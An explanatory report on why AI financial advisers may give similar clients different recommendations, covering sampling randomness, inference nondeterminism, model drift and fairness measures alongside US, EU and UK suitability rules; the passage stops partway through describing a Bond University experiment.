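# Consistency of AI Financial Advice Under Suitability and Fair Treatment Rules

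## How AI advice can differ between similar clients

An AI financial adviser is software that makes recommendations about a particular person's money, such as holding 60% of savings in stocks or moving idle cash into a higher-interest account. Professional human advisers generally work under conduct rules that require them to learn enough about a client to give suitable advice and to treat customers fairly. AI systems now give the same sort of advice to very large numbers of people, and two people in the same position may get different answers. Both answers may be suitable, since more than one portfolio can suit the same person, but something other than the clients' circumstances must have affected the advice.

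### Who gives the advice, and to how many people

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses fixed rules to turn a client's questionnaire answers into a portfolio, so two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. Roberts (2026), in *Should you trust AI to manage your money?*, dates the first wave of these services to about 2016 and reports the view of a product manager at the US broker Robinhood that they sorted every customer into one of roughly 20 fund mixes.

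A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text word by word. Some licensed firms now build their advice around one. Era, a San Francisco startup, is registered as an investment adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and has no human advisers dealing with clients, according to InvestmentNews' *No advisors, no problem?* (2026). Its chief executive promises consistent guidance to people with similar circumstances and goals. Era's clients choose investments from ready-made portfolio mixes, which leaves less room for variation. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also offers an SEC-registered AI adviser that clients reach by chat.

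A general chat assistant is not a registered adviser. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, US users can connect their bank accounts and credit reports and ask about their own balances. But ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act in the client's interest), and it cannot move money or make trades.

Survey estimates of how many people use these tools vary widely, and the highest come from 2025. In JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*, 51% of 4,000 US consumers surveyed in July 2025 said they had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025) reports that Lloyds Banking Group put the UK figure at 56% of adults, more than 28 million people, counting any use in the past year for budgeting, saving or looking up information about money.

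Several polls from 2026 give much lower numbers. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 25% of 1,000 US adults had used AI for their finances and that 5% had made a specific investment because of it. *AI Consumer Research* (2026), a survey by Yonder for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 16% of 5,026 consumers currently used AI for a personal finance task. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup study in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance used AI, compared with 32% who used a professional adviser. Three-quarters of Americans had sought guidance, so about 13 or 14% of all adults had used AI for it.

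Wording probably explains much of the gap, because "information" covers far more than advice does. There is also reason to doubt the top of the range. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) measured chatbot use for any purpose, but JD Power had found the same share for money questions alone seven months earlier. Both figures can be right only if nearly every chatbot user asks about money or JD Power's respondents counted other software too.

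The relevant figure for consistency is how many people ask an AI system what to do. In the FCA's survey, 61% of those who used AI for personal finance asked it what to do, or roughly one UK consumer in ten. Fewer act on the answer alone. Among people who used AI while choosing investments, 78% compared its advice with other information and 18% followed its suggestion. The totals are still large. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money each month.

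### One client, from facts to recommendation

Robin, an invented client, is 42, earns $70,000 a year in a secure job, has $60,000 in savings and plans to retire at 67. Robin could live with losing at most a fifth of the savings in a bad year, and wants to know what percentage of them to hold in stocks (the stock share).

The chain starts with these facts and Robin's stated risk tolerance, meaning how much loss Robin says would be bearable. Salary and savings exist whether or not Robin mentions them, but an adviser learns Robin's risk tolerance only by asking, and answers to questions about hypothetical losses can be inconsistent.

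Similar clients can also get different advice because they write different prompts (the text given to the model). A robo-adviser's form asks everyone the same questions, whereas a chat assistant takes whatever the client types. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts in their own words, first describing their finances and then seeking advice on spending and on investing. The prompts left a lot out. Only 6% of participants mentioned liquidity, meaning money they could get at quickly, while 83% of the model's replies did, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026).

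A prompt can also contain material that Robin never typed. ChatGPT can draw on linked accounts and on "financial memories", which are details stored from earlier conversations. When OpenAI launched the feature, it published two replies to the same request for help saving a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, the reply gave generic examples, such as an automatic transfer of $75 or $150 a week. With linked accounts, it set a savings target of $500 to $750 a month and proposed monthly caps of $450 on dining and $300 on shopping.

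An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software typically picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer, including its figures.

The AI gives its recommendation in prose, which somebody has to turn into an order. "Mostly diversified stock funds, with some bonds" could mean 60% or 80% in stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues used a second LLM to convert each reply into figures, but Robin would have to guess.

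Finally, a firm may check the recommendation before the client acts on it. Human advisers guide the AI tool behind Robinhood's Strategies service, which has 250,000 customers. Such a check can catch a stray answer, though two reviewers may also disagree. No adviser reviews a general chat assistant's answers, and OpenAI tells users that they are responsible for their own decisions.

### Five sources of difference

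Suppose an AI adviser recommends that Robin hold 60% in stocks, but recommends 75% to Robin's colleague, or to Robin a month later. Any of five things could have caused the difference.

An LLM can give two similar clients different advice even when their prompts are identical. This is called sampling variance, and a robo-adviser with fixed rules has none. Measuring it requires keeping the whole prompt constant, including the parts the clients didn't type. If two people type the same sentence into ChatGPT but only one has linked a bank account, their prompts are different.

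The second answer may have come from a different model or a new version of the same one. When OpenAI launched its finance feature in May 2026, conversations with linked accounts ran by default on GPT-5.5 Thinking, while Pro subscribers could also use GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI scored the two at 79 and 82.5 out of 100 on its own benchmark of finance tasks, so the price of a subscription could affect the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar main results from GPT-5.2, the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but those results are patterns across many simulated people. Two models can produce the same pattern and still give Robin different advice. If the newer model gives better advice, that could be used to defend the difference, but it is also a reason to move every client to the newer model.

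Robin may have answered differently. Robin describes their attitude to loss as "moderate" in March and "cautious" in April, with no change in income, savings or plans. Researchers look for such shifts with a retest, asking the same person the same question again later. An adviser can handle both answers correctly and still make two different recommendations. An outside observer can't tell whether Robin was in a passing mood or had changed their mind.

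Similar clients may get different advice because a prompt contains a detail that should not matter, such as a demographic cue, which is a sign of gender, race, religion, caste or similar identity in the information the adviser receives. Choukhmane and colleagues used a matched-pair test, which compares recommendations for two profiles that differ in one chosen detail. They randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not state the writer's gender, and the model recommended more stocks when the label was male.

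Ordinary wording is harder to classify. MIT Sloan reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used words such as "strategy" and "crypto". If Robin writes "grocery" because the food bill is a strain, that strain is relevant to the advice, but the word shouldn't affect the advice if Robin just talks about money that way.

Lastly, the colleague's circumstances may differ from Robin's. A 28-year-old with the same savings, no dependants and a higher tolerance for loss has good reason to hold more stocks than Robin, and recommending 60% stocks to both could be a mistake. LLMs respond to circumstances to some degree. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, the recommended stock share fell with age after 45.

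Only a real difference in circumstances justifies different advice. Suitability rules, which legally require a recommendation to fit the client, also require an adviser to respond to such a difference. But it is impossible to tell from a single pair of answers, 60% and 75%, what caused them to differ. Identifying the cause requires a test that changes one link in the chain and holds the others constant.

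### Similar clients and material differences

Clients are similar if they match on every fact that should affect the recommendation, even if they differ in name, neighbourhood or wording. The date must also match, because advice may rightly change when interest rates move.

A difference between recommendations is material if it is large enough to matter to the client's money or risk. On savings of $60,000, a difference of two percentage points in the stock share is $1,200. If stocks then fell by 30% and everything else held its value, the higher share would cost the client an extra $360. The difference between 60% and 75% in stocks is $9,000, and the same fall would cost an extra $2,700. The 75% share would also break Robin's limit of losing no more than a fifth of the savings, because the loss would be 22.5%, compared with 18% at the 60% share.

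Small differences in advice can add up to material gaps in wealth. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who followed an LLM's advice year after year, and the differences in advice between groups of prompt writers led to wealth gaps of about 4 to 6% at age 60.

### Individual fairness as a bound

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), and it usually goes by the name of individual fairness. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's view of justice as consistency. In the general form found in *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), it is a bound that must hold for every pair of people. Applied to advice, it reads:

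distance between two recommendations ≤ L × distance between the two clients

The Lipschitz constant, L, limits how fast advice may change as clients become less alike. Suppose the distance between clients runs from 0 to 1, the distance between recommendations is the difference in stock allocation, and L is 50 percentage points. Two clients 0.1 apart may then receive stock allocations that differ by up to 5 points, and two clients 0.5 apart may receive allocations that differ by up to 25 points. Clients at a distance of zero must receive the same recommendation.

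The bound only limits how much advice can differ between clients. An adviser that told everyone to hold 60% in stocks, whatever their ages and debts, would satisfy it, so it cannot replace a requirement that the advice suit each client.

The original version in *Fairness Through Awareness* compares odds, not single outcomes. Each person faces a probability distribution over possible results, and the statistical distance between two people's distributions must not exceed the distance between the people. Suppose a model recommends 50% on half of its runs and 70% on the other half, both to Robin and to an exact match for Robin. Their odds are identical, so the original bound holds, but half of the time their recommendations differ by 20 points. An LLM can therefore pass a fairness test on its odds even when the advice people receive would fail it.

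Statistical distance also ignores the size of the difference between recommendations. If the AI always recommends 60% in stocks to one client and 61% to another, the distance is the same as if it always recommended 60% and 10%. A distance in percentage points suits stock allocations better.

Individual fairness also does not by itself make average outcomes equal between groups. Dwork and colleagues worked out the conditions on the distance between people under which it does.

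### Which facts enter the distance

The formula does not settle the hardest question, how to measure the distance between two clients. *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that this task falls to the people who set the policy and is not simple, since people who count as similar for one purpose may not for another. Subtracting one person's attributes from another's is not enough. *Towards Fair Predictions* gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who look very different on paper but may have a similar risk of stroke. Similarly, a 60-year-old client with a generous guaranteed pension may be able to bear losses as well as a 40-year-old without a pension, while two 42-year-olds with equal savings are very different clients if only one plans to retire at 50.

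Differences by gender are the most contested. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that Choukhmane and colleagues find it hard to say why the model recommended fewer stocks to women. The difference may reflect bias in the training data, or reasonable assumptions about women's longer lives or greater aversion to risk. Longer lives are a doubtful justification, since a longer retirement is often a reason to hold more stocks. Greater risk aversion is a weak justification once a client has stated a risk tolerance, unless that answer is so unreliable that a group average still adds information. Even then, whether an adviser may use the average is a question of fairness that statistics cannot settle.

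The distance also has to be measured between clients, not between their prompts. Blumberg reports that people with low financial literacy conveyed less about their finances in their prompts and got advice that was less personalised. Two clients with the same savings, plans and tolerance for loss can therefore send very different prompts, and comparing only the prompts would make the different advice look justified. A robo-adviser avoids this problem by asking everyone the same questions on a form, but it misses whatever the form leaves out, such as a plan to buy a home. A chat assistant could ask for the missing facts before recommending anything.

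## What suitability and best-interest rules test

The rules that bind licensed advisers mostly concern one client at a time, whereas individual fairness compares two clients. A regulator compares a recommendation with that client's circumstances and decides whether the adviser had good grounds for it. The test doesn't include what the adviser told other clients, so two similar clients can get different advice without anyone breaking a rule.

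Suitability rules require advice to fit the client. Best-interest rules, which are newer and broader, also require advisers to put the client's interest ahead of their own.

### The American rules

US law treats broker-dealers and investment advisers separately. Broker-dealers carry out trades for customers and usually earn a commission on each one, while investment advisers usually manage a portfolio over time for a fee. The SEC issued its current standards for both on 5 June 2019.

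Under the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a broker who recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting the broker's own interest first. The rule's care obligation, which governs the quality of advice, requires "reasonable diligence, care, and skill". The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs well enough to believe that the recommendation could be right for at least some customers. The broker must also have a "reasonable basis to believe" that it is in the particular customer's best interest, given that person's investment profile. A series of recommended trades must not be excessive as a whole, even if each trade would meet the standard on its own.

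The investment profile covers age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, risk tolerance and anything else the customer discloses. For Robin, the most important facts are the 25 years until retirement, the secure salary and the loss limit of a fifth of the savings in a bad year. A broker who lacks enough of these facts to form a reasonable belief cannot make the recommendation. The broker may generally rely on what the customer says, unless "red flags" suggest it is wrong.

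The SEC meant the rule to go further than suitability. Regulators had already read the suitability rule as requiring advice "consistent with" the customer's best interests, but the SEC thought that wording allowed advice that fell short of them. Brokers must now always consider cost. They don't have to recommend the cheapest product, and recommending it without further analysis could break the rule. They should also consider the reasonable alternatives their firm offers. They don't have to evaluate every product, but the firm needs a reasonable process for narrowing the choices.

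The SEC judges a recommendation on the facts at the time, so a 60% stock share does not become a breach just because the market falls the next month. A broker must keep the information it collects from and gives to each customer for at least six years, but it need not write down its reasons for each recommendation. A firm could therefore have complete records of Robin's answers and the advice but no record of why the model recommended 60%.

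The rule remains in force. The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026) reports that about 2,183 firms must comply, each with an average paperwork burden of about 2,263 hours a year.

Investment advisers, including the AI-based services of Era and Coinbase, owe a fiduciary duty instead. The SEC (2019) described this duty in an interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and declined requests to turn it into detailed rule text. It consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, which the SEC treats as including suitability. The adviser must have "a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives", which for an ordinary investor means asking about finances, sophistication, experience and goals. The adviser must then reasonably believe that the advice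 serves those objectives, including whether the client is willing and able to bear the risk.

A contract can narrow the service an adviser provides, but it cannot waive the duty. The SEC cites court decisions that simple negligence is enough for a breach under one of the Act's main provisions, so good intentions would not be a defense for a firm that carelessly offered clients an erratic model.

The third American text is *2111. Suitability*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises broker-dealers. It has the same three levels, which it calls reasonable-basis, customer-specific and quantitative suitability. Since June 2020 it has applied only to recommendations that Regulation Best Interest does not cover, such as those a broker makes to a small company or a charity.

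FINRA Rule 2111 also excludes asset allocation models that rest on generally accepted investment theory and disclose their assumptions, as long as they don't recommend a particular security. This bears on Robin's question, because "hold 60% in stocks" may fall outside the rule, while "put 60% in this stock fund" falls inside it. The examples below assume that the adviser is licensed and names the funds. A later section covers which tools and statements the rules apply to.

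### The European and British rules

In the EU the test is in Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the main directive on investment services. A firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives to recommend what is "suitable for him" and in particular what matches "his risk tolerance and ability to bear losses". Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which contains the detailed rules, the firm needs a reasonable basis for concluding that the transaction meets the client's objectives, that the client can financially bear the risks, and that the client has the knowledge to understand them. If the firm can't get the necessary information, or if nothing it offers is suitable, it must not recommend anything.

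The EU rules are more specific than the American ones about the quality of the information clients give their advisers. Article 54 requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that this information is reliable. Any risk questionnaire must be fit for purpose, clients must be likely to understand the questions, and the firm should look for obvious inaccuracies. Article 55 lets a firm rely on a client's answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are "manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete".

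The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, says in its suitability guidelines (ESMA35-43-3172), which have applied since October 2023, that firms should not rely too heavily on clients' views of themselves. It is better to ask what loss a client would accept over a given period than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. Firms should also review the answers as a whole and ask the client about contradictions, such as a cautious attitude to risk combined with ambitious goals. As good practice, ESMA suggests checking whether a client's profile has changed too often or shortly before a recommendation, since staff may have nudged the client into a profile that makes a product look suitable.

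Robin shifted from "moderate" to "cautious" within a month without explanation, and a firm following these guidelines should ask why before it gives new advice.

ESMA's guidelines also come closer to a consistency requirement than anything else in these regimes. To keep automated suitability assessments consistent, firms should regularly monitor and test the algorithms, control changes to them, and have procedures for detecting errors and, if necessary, suspending the advice. ESMA had rule-based software in mind, but the wording is not limited to it. Guidelines are weaker than legislation, though EU law requires national regulators and firms to make every effort to comply with them.

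The EU came close to changing its test this year. In 2023 the European Commission proposed the Retail Investment Strategy, which would have required advisers to assess an appropriate range of products and, among those that suited the client and had similar features, recommend the most cost-efficient. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in December 2025, and Parliament's approval seemed a formality, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Kleinanleger-Schutz*. On 12 November 2026 Parliament adopted the package's regulation on information sheets for investment products but narrowly rejected its directive on investor protection.

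Opponents had different reasons. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, credits the result to EFAMA, the asset managers' lobby, which objected to the compliance burden. Austria's Social Democrats (SPÖ, 2026) voted against the deal because they thought it did too little to protect small investors. According to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, Parliament's research service, the file is now with the Council, where the member states sit. Article 25(2) keeps its existing wording in the meantime.

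When the UK left the EU, it kept the MiFID II test, which is now in the Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS), part of the FCA's rulebook. COBS 9A covers most advice on shares, bonds and funds and follows Article 25(2) closely. COBS 9 covers other investment business, such as advice on personal pensions, and requires a firm to "take reasonable steps to ensure" that a personal recommendation is suitable for its client. Under both chapters, the three criteria are the same as in the EU, and a firm must not make a recommendation without the necessary information. ESMA's 2023 guidelines don't apply in the UK. The FCA announced in late 2025 that it would consult on simplifying its advice rules, so the UK wording is less settled than the US wording.

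### Several suitable answers for one client

None of these rules requires an adviser to give two similar clients the same advice. Each concerns a recommendation for one client, described as "a particular retail customer", "the client" or "him". Where the texts mention consistency, they refer to the client's information or the firm's procedures.

They also allow for one client having several good options. When the SEC was drafting Regulation Best Interest, a majority of its Investor Advisory Committee wanted brokers to recommend what they reasonably believed to be the best available option, though that majority accepted that there would often be no single best one. The SEC did not adopt their wording and explained that "many different options may in fact be in the retail customer's best interest". It also said it did not expect every broker to follow the same process. The EU bars firms from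 recommending anything when no product is suitable, which likewise implies that several might be.

The width of the range depends on what the adviser knows. Suppose Robin has a limit on losses and also wants the $60,000 to double after inflation by age 67. The limit on losses then sets the maximum share in stocks, and the savings goal sets the minimum.

The ceiling on Robin's stock share is based on the same bad year as before, in which only stocks fall, by 30%. With a stock share of *s*, Robin would lose 0.30 × *s* of the savings. To keep that loss at or below 20%, *s* can be at most 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 67%.

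If stocks return 5% a year above inflation and bonds 1%, a portfolio with a stock share of *s* returns 1% + 4% × *s*. Doubling the money in 25 years takes a return of about 2.8% a year, so the floor for the stock share is 45%.

Under these assumptions, any stock allocation from about 45% to 67% fits Robin's profile. An adviser could argue for the lower end because smaller losses make it easier to stay invested, or for the upper end because a longer retirement needs more money. The rules leave that choice to the adviser's judgement.

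The range depends on how the adviser defines a bad year. In 2008 large US stocks lost 37%. An adviser who uses that loss as Robin's bad year gets a ceiling of 54% in stocks, so a 60% share would be too high. Two careful firms could therefore disagree about whether 60% is suitable for Robin, even if both understand the client correctly. But a single firm ought to define a bad year the same way for every client, and no regime gives it a reason to use different definitions for two clients who have said the same things.

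Missing information widens the range of defensible stock shares. If Robin had named no goal, there would be no floor at 45%, and if Robin had set no limit on losses, there would be no ceiling at 67%. Without either, an adviser could defend almost any stock share. But advisers have a duty to collect this information, and one who knows that little about a client has no basis for a recommendation. A firm therefore can't excuse widely varying answers by saying it hardly knew its clients.

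### Two similar clients, two answers

Sam, another invented client, matches Robin on every fact that should affect the advice. Both go to the same adviser on the same day.

In the first case the adviser tells Sam to hold 50% in stocks and Robin 60%. Both figures lie within the range, so all of the regimes allow them, and neither client could show that the recommendation was unsuitable or against their interest. If returns follow the assumptions above, Sam's savings reach about $125,600 in today's money at 67 and Robin's reach about $138,400, a difference of almost $13,000.

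In the second case, Sam is told 10% and Robin 60%. Sam's savings would grow to about $84,900, which is $35,100 short of the goal. The recommendation satisfies the risk part of each test, because Sam is in no danger of losing a fifth of the money, but it fails the objectives part.

| Rule | Sam 50%, Robin 60% | Sam 10%, Robin 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest | Both pass, since the broker need not find the single best option | Sam's fails, because a 25-year horizon and a growth goal give no reasonable basis for it |
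| Investment advisers' fiduciary duty | Both pass if the adviser inquired into each client's objectives | Sam's fails, and carelessness is enough for a breach |
| FINRA Rule 2111, if the money belonged to a small company with the same profile | Both pass | Sam's fails customer-specific suitability |
| MiFID II and Delegated Regulation 2017/565 | Both pass, though the firm should be able to show that it tests its algorithm | Sam's fails the criterion on objectives |
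| COBS 9 and 9A | Both pass | Sam's fails on objectives, and under COBS 9 the firm could argue only that it had taken reasonable steps |

A regulator might be slower to act on Sam's 10% than the table suggests. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC singles out only risky products for caution, such as speculative derivatives, penny stocks and funds that use borrowed money. Overly cautious advice causes no sudden loss to complain about, and Sam may not notice the shortfall for twenty years.

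Robin's 60% and Sam's 10% are 50 points apart, and Robin's suitable range is about 22 points wide. Two answers further apart than the width of the suitable range can't both lie inside it, so at least one of them is wrong. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which. If Robin and Sam were both a year from retirement and could afford to lose only 5% of their savings, the ceiling would be about 17%, so Sam's 10% would be reasonable and Robin's 60% a serious failure.

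A smaller gap doesn't show that both answers are right. At 60% and 75% the two clients are only 15 points apart, but 75% breaks the limit on losses. Someone who sees only the size of the gap can sometimes be sure of a breach, but needs the clients' profiles and the firm's assumptions to rule one out.

The 10-point gap is at most weak evidence of a poor process. If the firm can show that two human advisers weighed the same facts and chose different points in the range, the gap needs no further explanation. If one piece of software produced both figures from the same facts, a regulator may reasonably ask what other results it produces. That question concerns the firm's controls, which fall under ESMA's guidance on algorithms in the EU and under the compliance obligation in Regulation Best Interest, which requires written policies designed to achieve compliance with the rest of the rule.

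### When a changed answer becomes a trade

The rules are stricter about inconsistency when both answers go to the same client. Suppose Robin asks in May, is told to hold 60% in stocks, and invests accordingly. In June Robin asks again, is told 50%, and sells $6,000 of stock funds to buy bonds, though nothing in Robin's life has changed. Each answer is suitable on its own, but the second has led Robin to trade for no reason, and perhaps to pay tax and dealing costs.

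American rules address this by banning excessive series of trades. FINRA sets no single test for what is excessive but mentions the turnover rate, which is the value of purchases in a year divided by the average value of the account. Regulators have generally treated a rate of six as a sign of excessive trading. If the adviser moved Robin between 60% and 50% every month for a year, the twelve switches would add up to $72,000 of purchases on a $60,000 account, a turnover rate of 1.2. Those trades would be pointless, but the rate is well below six. Monthly switches between 60% and 10% would add up to $360,000 of purchases, a rate of six.

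The EU rule covers smaller changes in advice. Under Article 54 of the Delegated Regulation, a firm whose advice involves switching investments must analyse the costs and benefits and be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits are greater. An adviser that moves Robin from 60% to 50% will struggle to show this, since 60% was suitable in May and still is. The firm could avoid the problem by giving the model Robin's current holdings and its own earlier advice, and recommending a change only when Robin's circumstances or the firm's view of the markets have changed.

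This remedy protects clients who come back. It does nothing for Sam, who has no earlier advice for the model to follow.

### Whether an answer needs to be repeatable

These rules require a reasonable basis or a reasonable belief, but none of them mentions repeatability. If an LLM gives 60% on one run and 50% on the next, that raises the question of whether either figure meets the requirement.

One view is that advice that varies in this way has no basis. A basis for advice is a reason that supports it, and if the same facts lead to 50% now and 60% an hour later, the facts don't explain the figure. In the EU, the firm must give Robin a suitability report explaining how the recommendation meets Robin's objectives and circumstances. A paragraph about a 25-year horizon and a moderate attitude to loss would fit either number equally well, so on this view it gives no reason to prefer the one Robin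 happened to get.

Those who hold this view can also point out that the SEC judges a broker on the information reasonably known at the time. A firm that has tested its model and seen its answers vary knows that Robin's figure was at least partly due to chance. The firm must also tell customers, in general terms, the basis for its recommendations. "Our software weighs your goals and your tolerance for loss" would be incomplete if chance also affects the recommendation.

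The opposing view relies on the wording of the care obligation, which requires the broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. A broker can have that basis for both 50% and 60%, and no rule requires the broker to rank the two. If both are good for Robin, choosing between them at random does not wrong Robin. Robin might also hear 50% from one human broker and 60% from another at the same firm, and the SEC plainly tolerates that.

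Repeatability is also a poor sign of quality. A robo-adviser with a mistake in its formula gives the same bad answer every time. A firm can make an LLM much more consistent by having the software always choose the most probable next word, but this doesn't give the advice a better basis. If the most probable answer is wrong for Robin, everyone like Robin gets the wrong answer.

The two views differ on whether the adviser needs a reasonable basis for the exact figure or only for the judgement that the figure is good enough for this client. The American and European texts support the second reading. They refer to a belief about the recommendation and leave room for alternatives, and a rule that required grounds for choosing 60% over 59% would put most human advisers in breach. Advice can therefore vary within the suitable range and still have a reasonable basis.

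But the firm has to know that the answers stay within the range. Suppose it runs Robin's profile 100 times and gets 98 answers between 45% and 67% and two at 10%. If it passes on whatever comes out, its only reason to trust any one answer is that the model is usually right. Among 100,000 clients like Robin, a 2% failure rate would mean 2,000 unsuitable recommendations, and the firm would have known the rate beforehand. The first view is persuasive here because the firm had no better grounds for sending out the 98 suitable answers than the two unsuitable ones.

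If the firm checks each answer before the client sees it, it can give a reason for believing that the answers it lets through are suitable. It works out the suitable range from Robin's profile and blocks anything outside it. Brokers have long had similar checks, such as the exception reports the SEC mentions, which pick out transactions that fall outside limits the firm has set. The SEC adds that the process matters more when a recommendation looks less reasonable for the client on its face. A 10% stock share for a 42-year-old saving for retirement is one such recommendation.

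Such a check works only if the limits come from outside the model being checked. An LLM that chooses its own assumption for a bad year may use a 30% fall on one run and a 37% fall on the next. Robin's ceiling then moves from 67% to 54%, so a 60% allocation can pass one day and fail another. The firm has to set those assumptions itself and apply the same ones to every client. It also has to record them, along with the prompt, the model version and the answer, so that it can reconstruct how a recommendation was made even if the model would not produce it again.

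## The same client run twice, and through different models

A firm that keeps a full record of a recommendation may still be unable to make the software produce it again. Robin's facts, the prompt and the model's name can all stay the same while the advice changes. Some of this variation is deliberate randomness, and some comes from the computers that run the model. Providers also change models without renaming them.

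### How one prompt leads to two figures

The probabilities from which an LLM's next word is drawn start out as scores, one for each possible word. The formula that converts them includes a setting called the temperature, T:

probability of word *i* = e^(score of *i* ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all words)

Suppose the model is about to name Robin's stock share, and the only candidates are "60", with a score of 2, and "50", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "60" has a probability of 73% and "50" has 27%. If Robin and Sam send identical prompts, they get different figures 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "60" rises to 88%, and their figures differ 21% of the time. At 0.2, they differ about 1% of the time. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the candidate with the highest score.

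Chance also affects the sentences before the figure, so a reply that begins with Robin's secure job may end with a higher stock share than one that begins with Robin's dislike of losses.

Lowering the temperature, a seemingly easy fix for inconsistent answers, isn't always possible. OpenAI did not let users set it to zero for GPT-5.2, the main model that Choukhmane and colleagues studied.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

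Models can answer the same question differently even at temperature zero. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on multiple-choice questions from eight standard tests, running each question ten times at temperature zero with every other setting fixed. Accuracy on the same test varied by up to 15% between runs. On 282 professional accounting questions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 67% of the questions, but produced identical text for under 5%. Longer replies were less stable than short ones, which suggests that financial advice in prose may vary more than short answers do. When the researchers ran one of the smaller models on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output never varied.

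Those models are old, but the suggested cause, the way companies serve many users at once, still applies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explained the mechanism. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

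The order in which an LLM adds numbers depends on the batch, the group of requests that the machine processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so their activity can slightly change the rounding in Robin's calculation. This usually doesn't affect the answer. But when two words have almost equal scores, the rounding can reverse their order, and the model then chooses every later word based on different preceding text.

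*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, ran their own tests on financial tasks such as answering questions about company filings. Two small models gave identical text on all 16 runs, while a model about fifteen times larger scored 12.5% for consistency. The researchers conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but they tested only five models, served by different systems, so it is hard to be sure that size was the reason. Their measure also counts any change of wording as a failure, even when both replies give the same advice, such as holding 60% in stocks.

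*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which output could diverge even without batching. Requests were sent one at a time so that other users' traffic could not interfere, but output could still differ when the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening. An AI adviser that places the same long instructions before every client's question is likely to trigger such reuse. The paper also cites a study in which test scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

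A developer can make a model's random choices repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this addresses variation from sampling but not from batches. Small differences also accumulate over a conversation, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), so a recommendation reached after ten exchanges has had more chances to diverge from a similar client's than one given after a single question.

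### When the model changes behind its name

A difference between two runs counts as sampling variance only if the same model answered both times. Robin can't easily check this, because a provider may update a model, compress it to save money or change the software that runs it without changing the name on the screen. The resulting change in answers over time is usually called version drift.

Some changes in a model's behavior are accidental. Khatchadourian and Franco report that in September 2025 Anthropic traced odd replies from its Claude models to a faulty version of the code that picks the next word, which misbehaved only at certain batch sizes. No one had decided to change the model, and a client whose request landed in an affected batch could not have known. Outsiders can sometimes detect a deliberate substitution. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares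 a service's outputs over time to see whether the provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. An advice firm could do the same by sending the service a fixed set of client profiles every week and looking for a shift in the recommended allocation to stocks.

A client may also get different advice on the same day because a chat service can route requests to different models. It may use a quick, cheap model or a slower one that reasons at length, depending on the client's subscription, the load on the service or how hard the question seems. Choukhmane and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at its low-effort setting because fast models handle most consumer requests. Studies that test a company's strongest model may therefore describe advice that many of its users never receive.

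### The Bond University experiment

The fullest test of reruns and model choice together is *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026), from Bond University in Australia. Agliata and Hasso invented clients from nine attributes: risk tolerance, time horizon, goal, income, age, marital status, employment, gender and ethnicity. They drew 1,000 profiles from the 17,496 possible combinations and ran each one five times through each of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which produced 15,000 recommendations.

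Every prompt cast the model as a financial adviser to a named client with $200,000 to invest. One client, for example, was Michael Anderson, 28, self-employed on $300,000 a year, single, with an aggressive attitude to risk and a house deposit to fund in five years. The model had to choose one of three portfolios:

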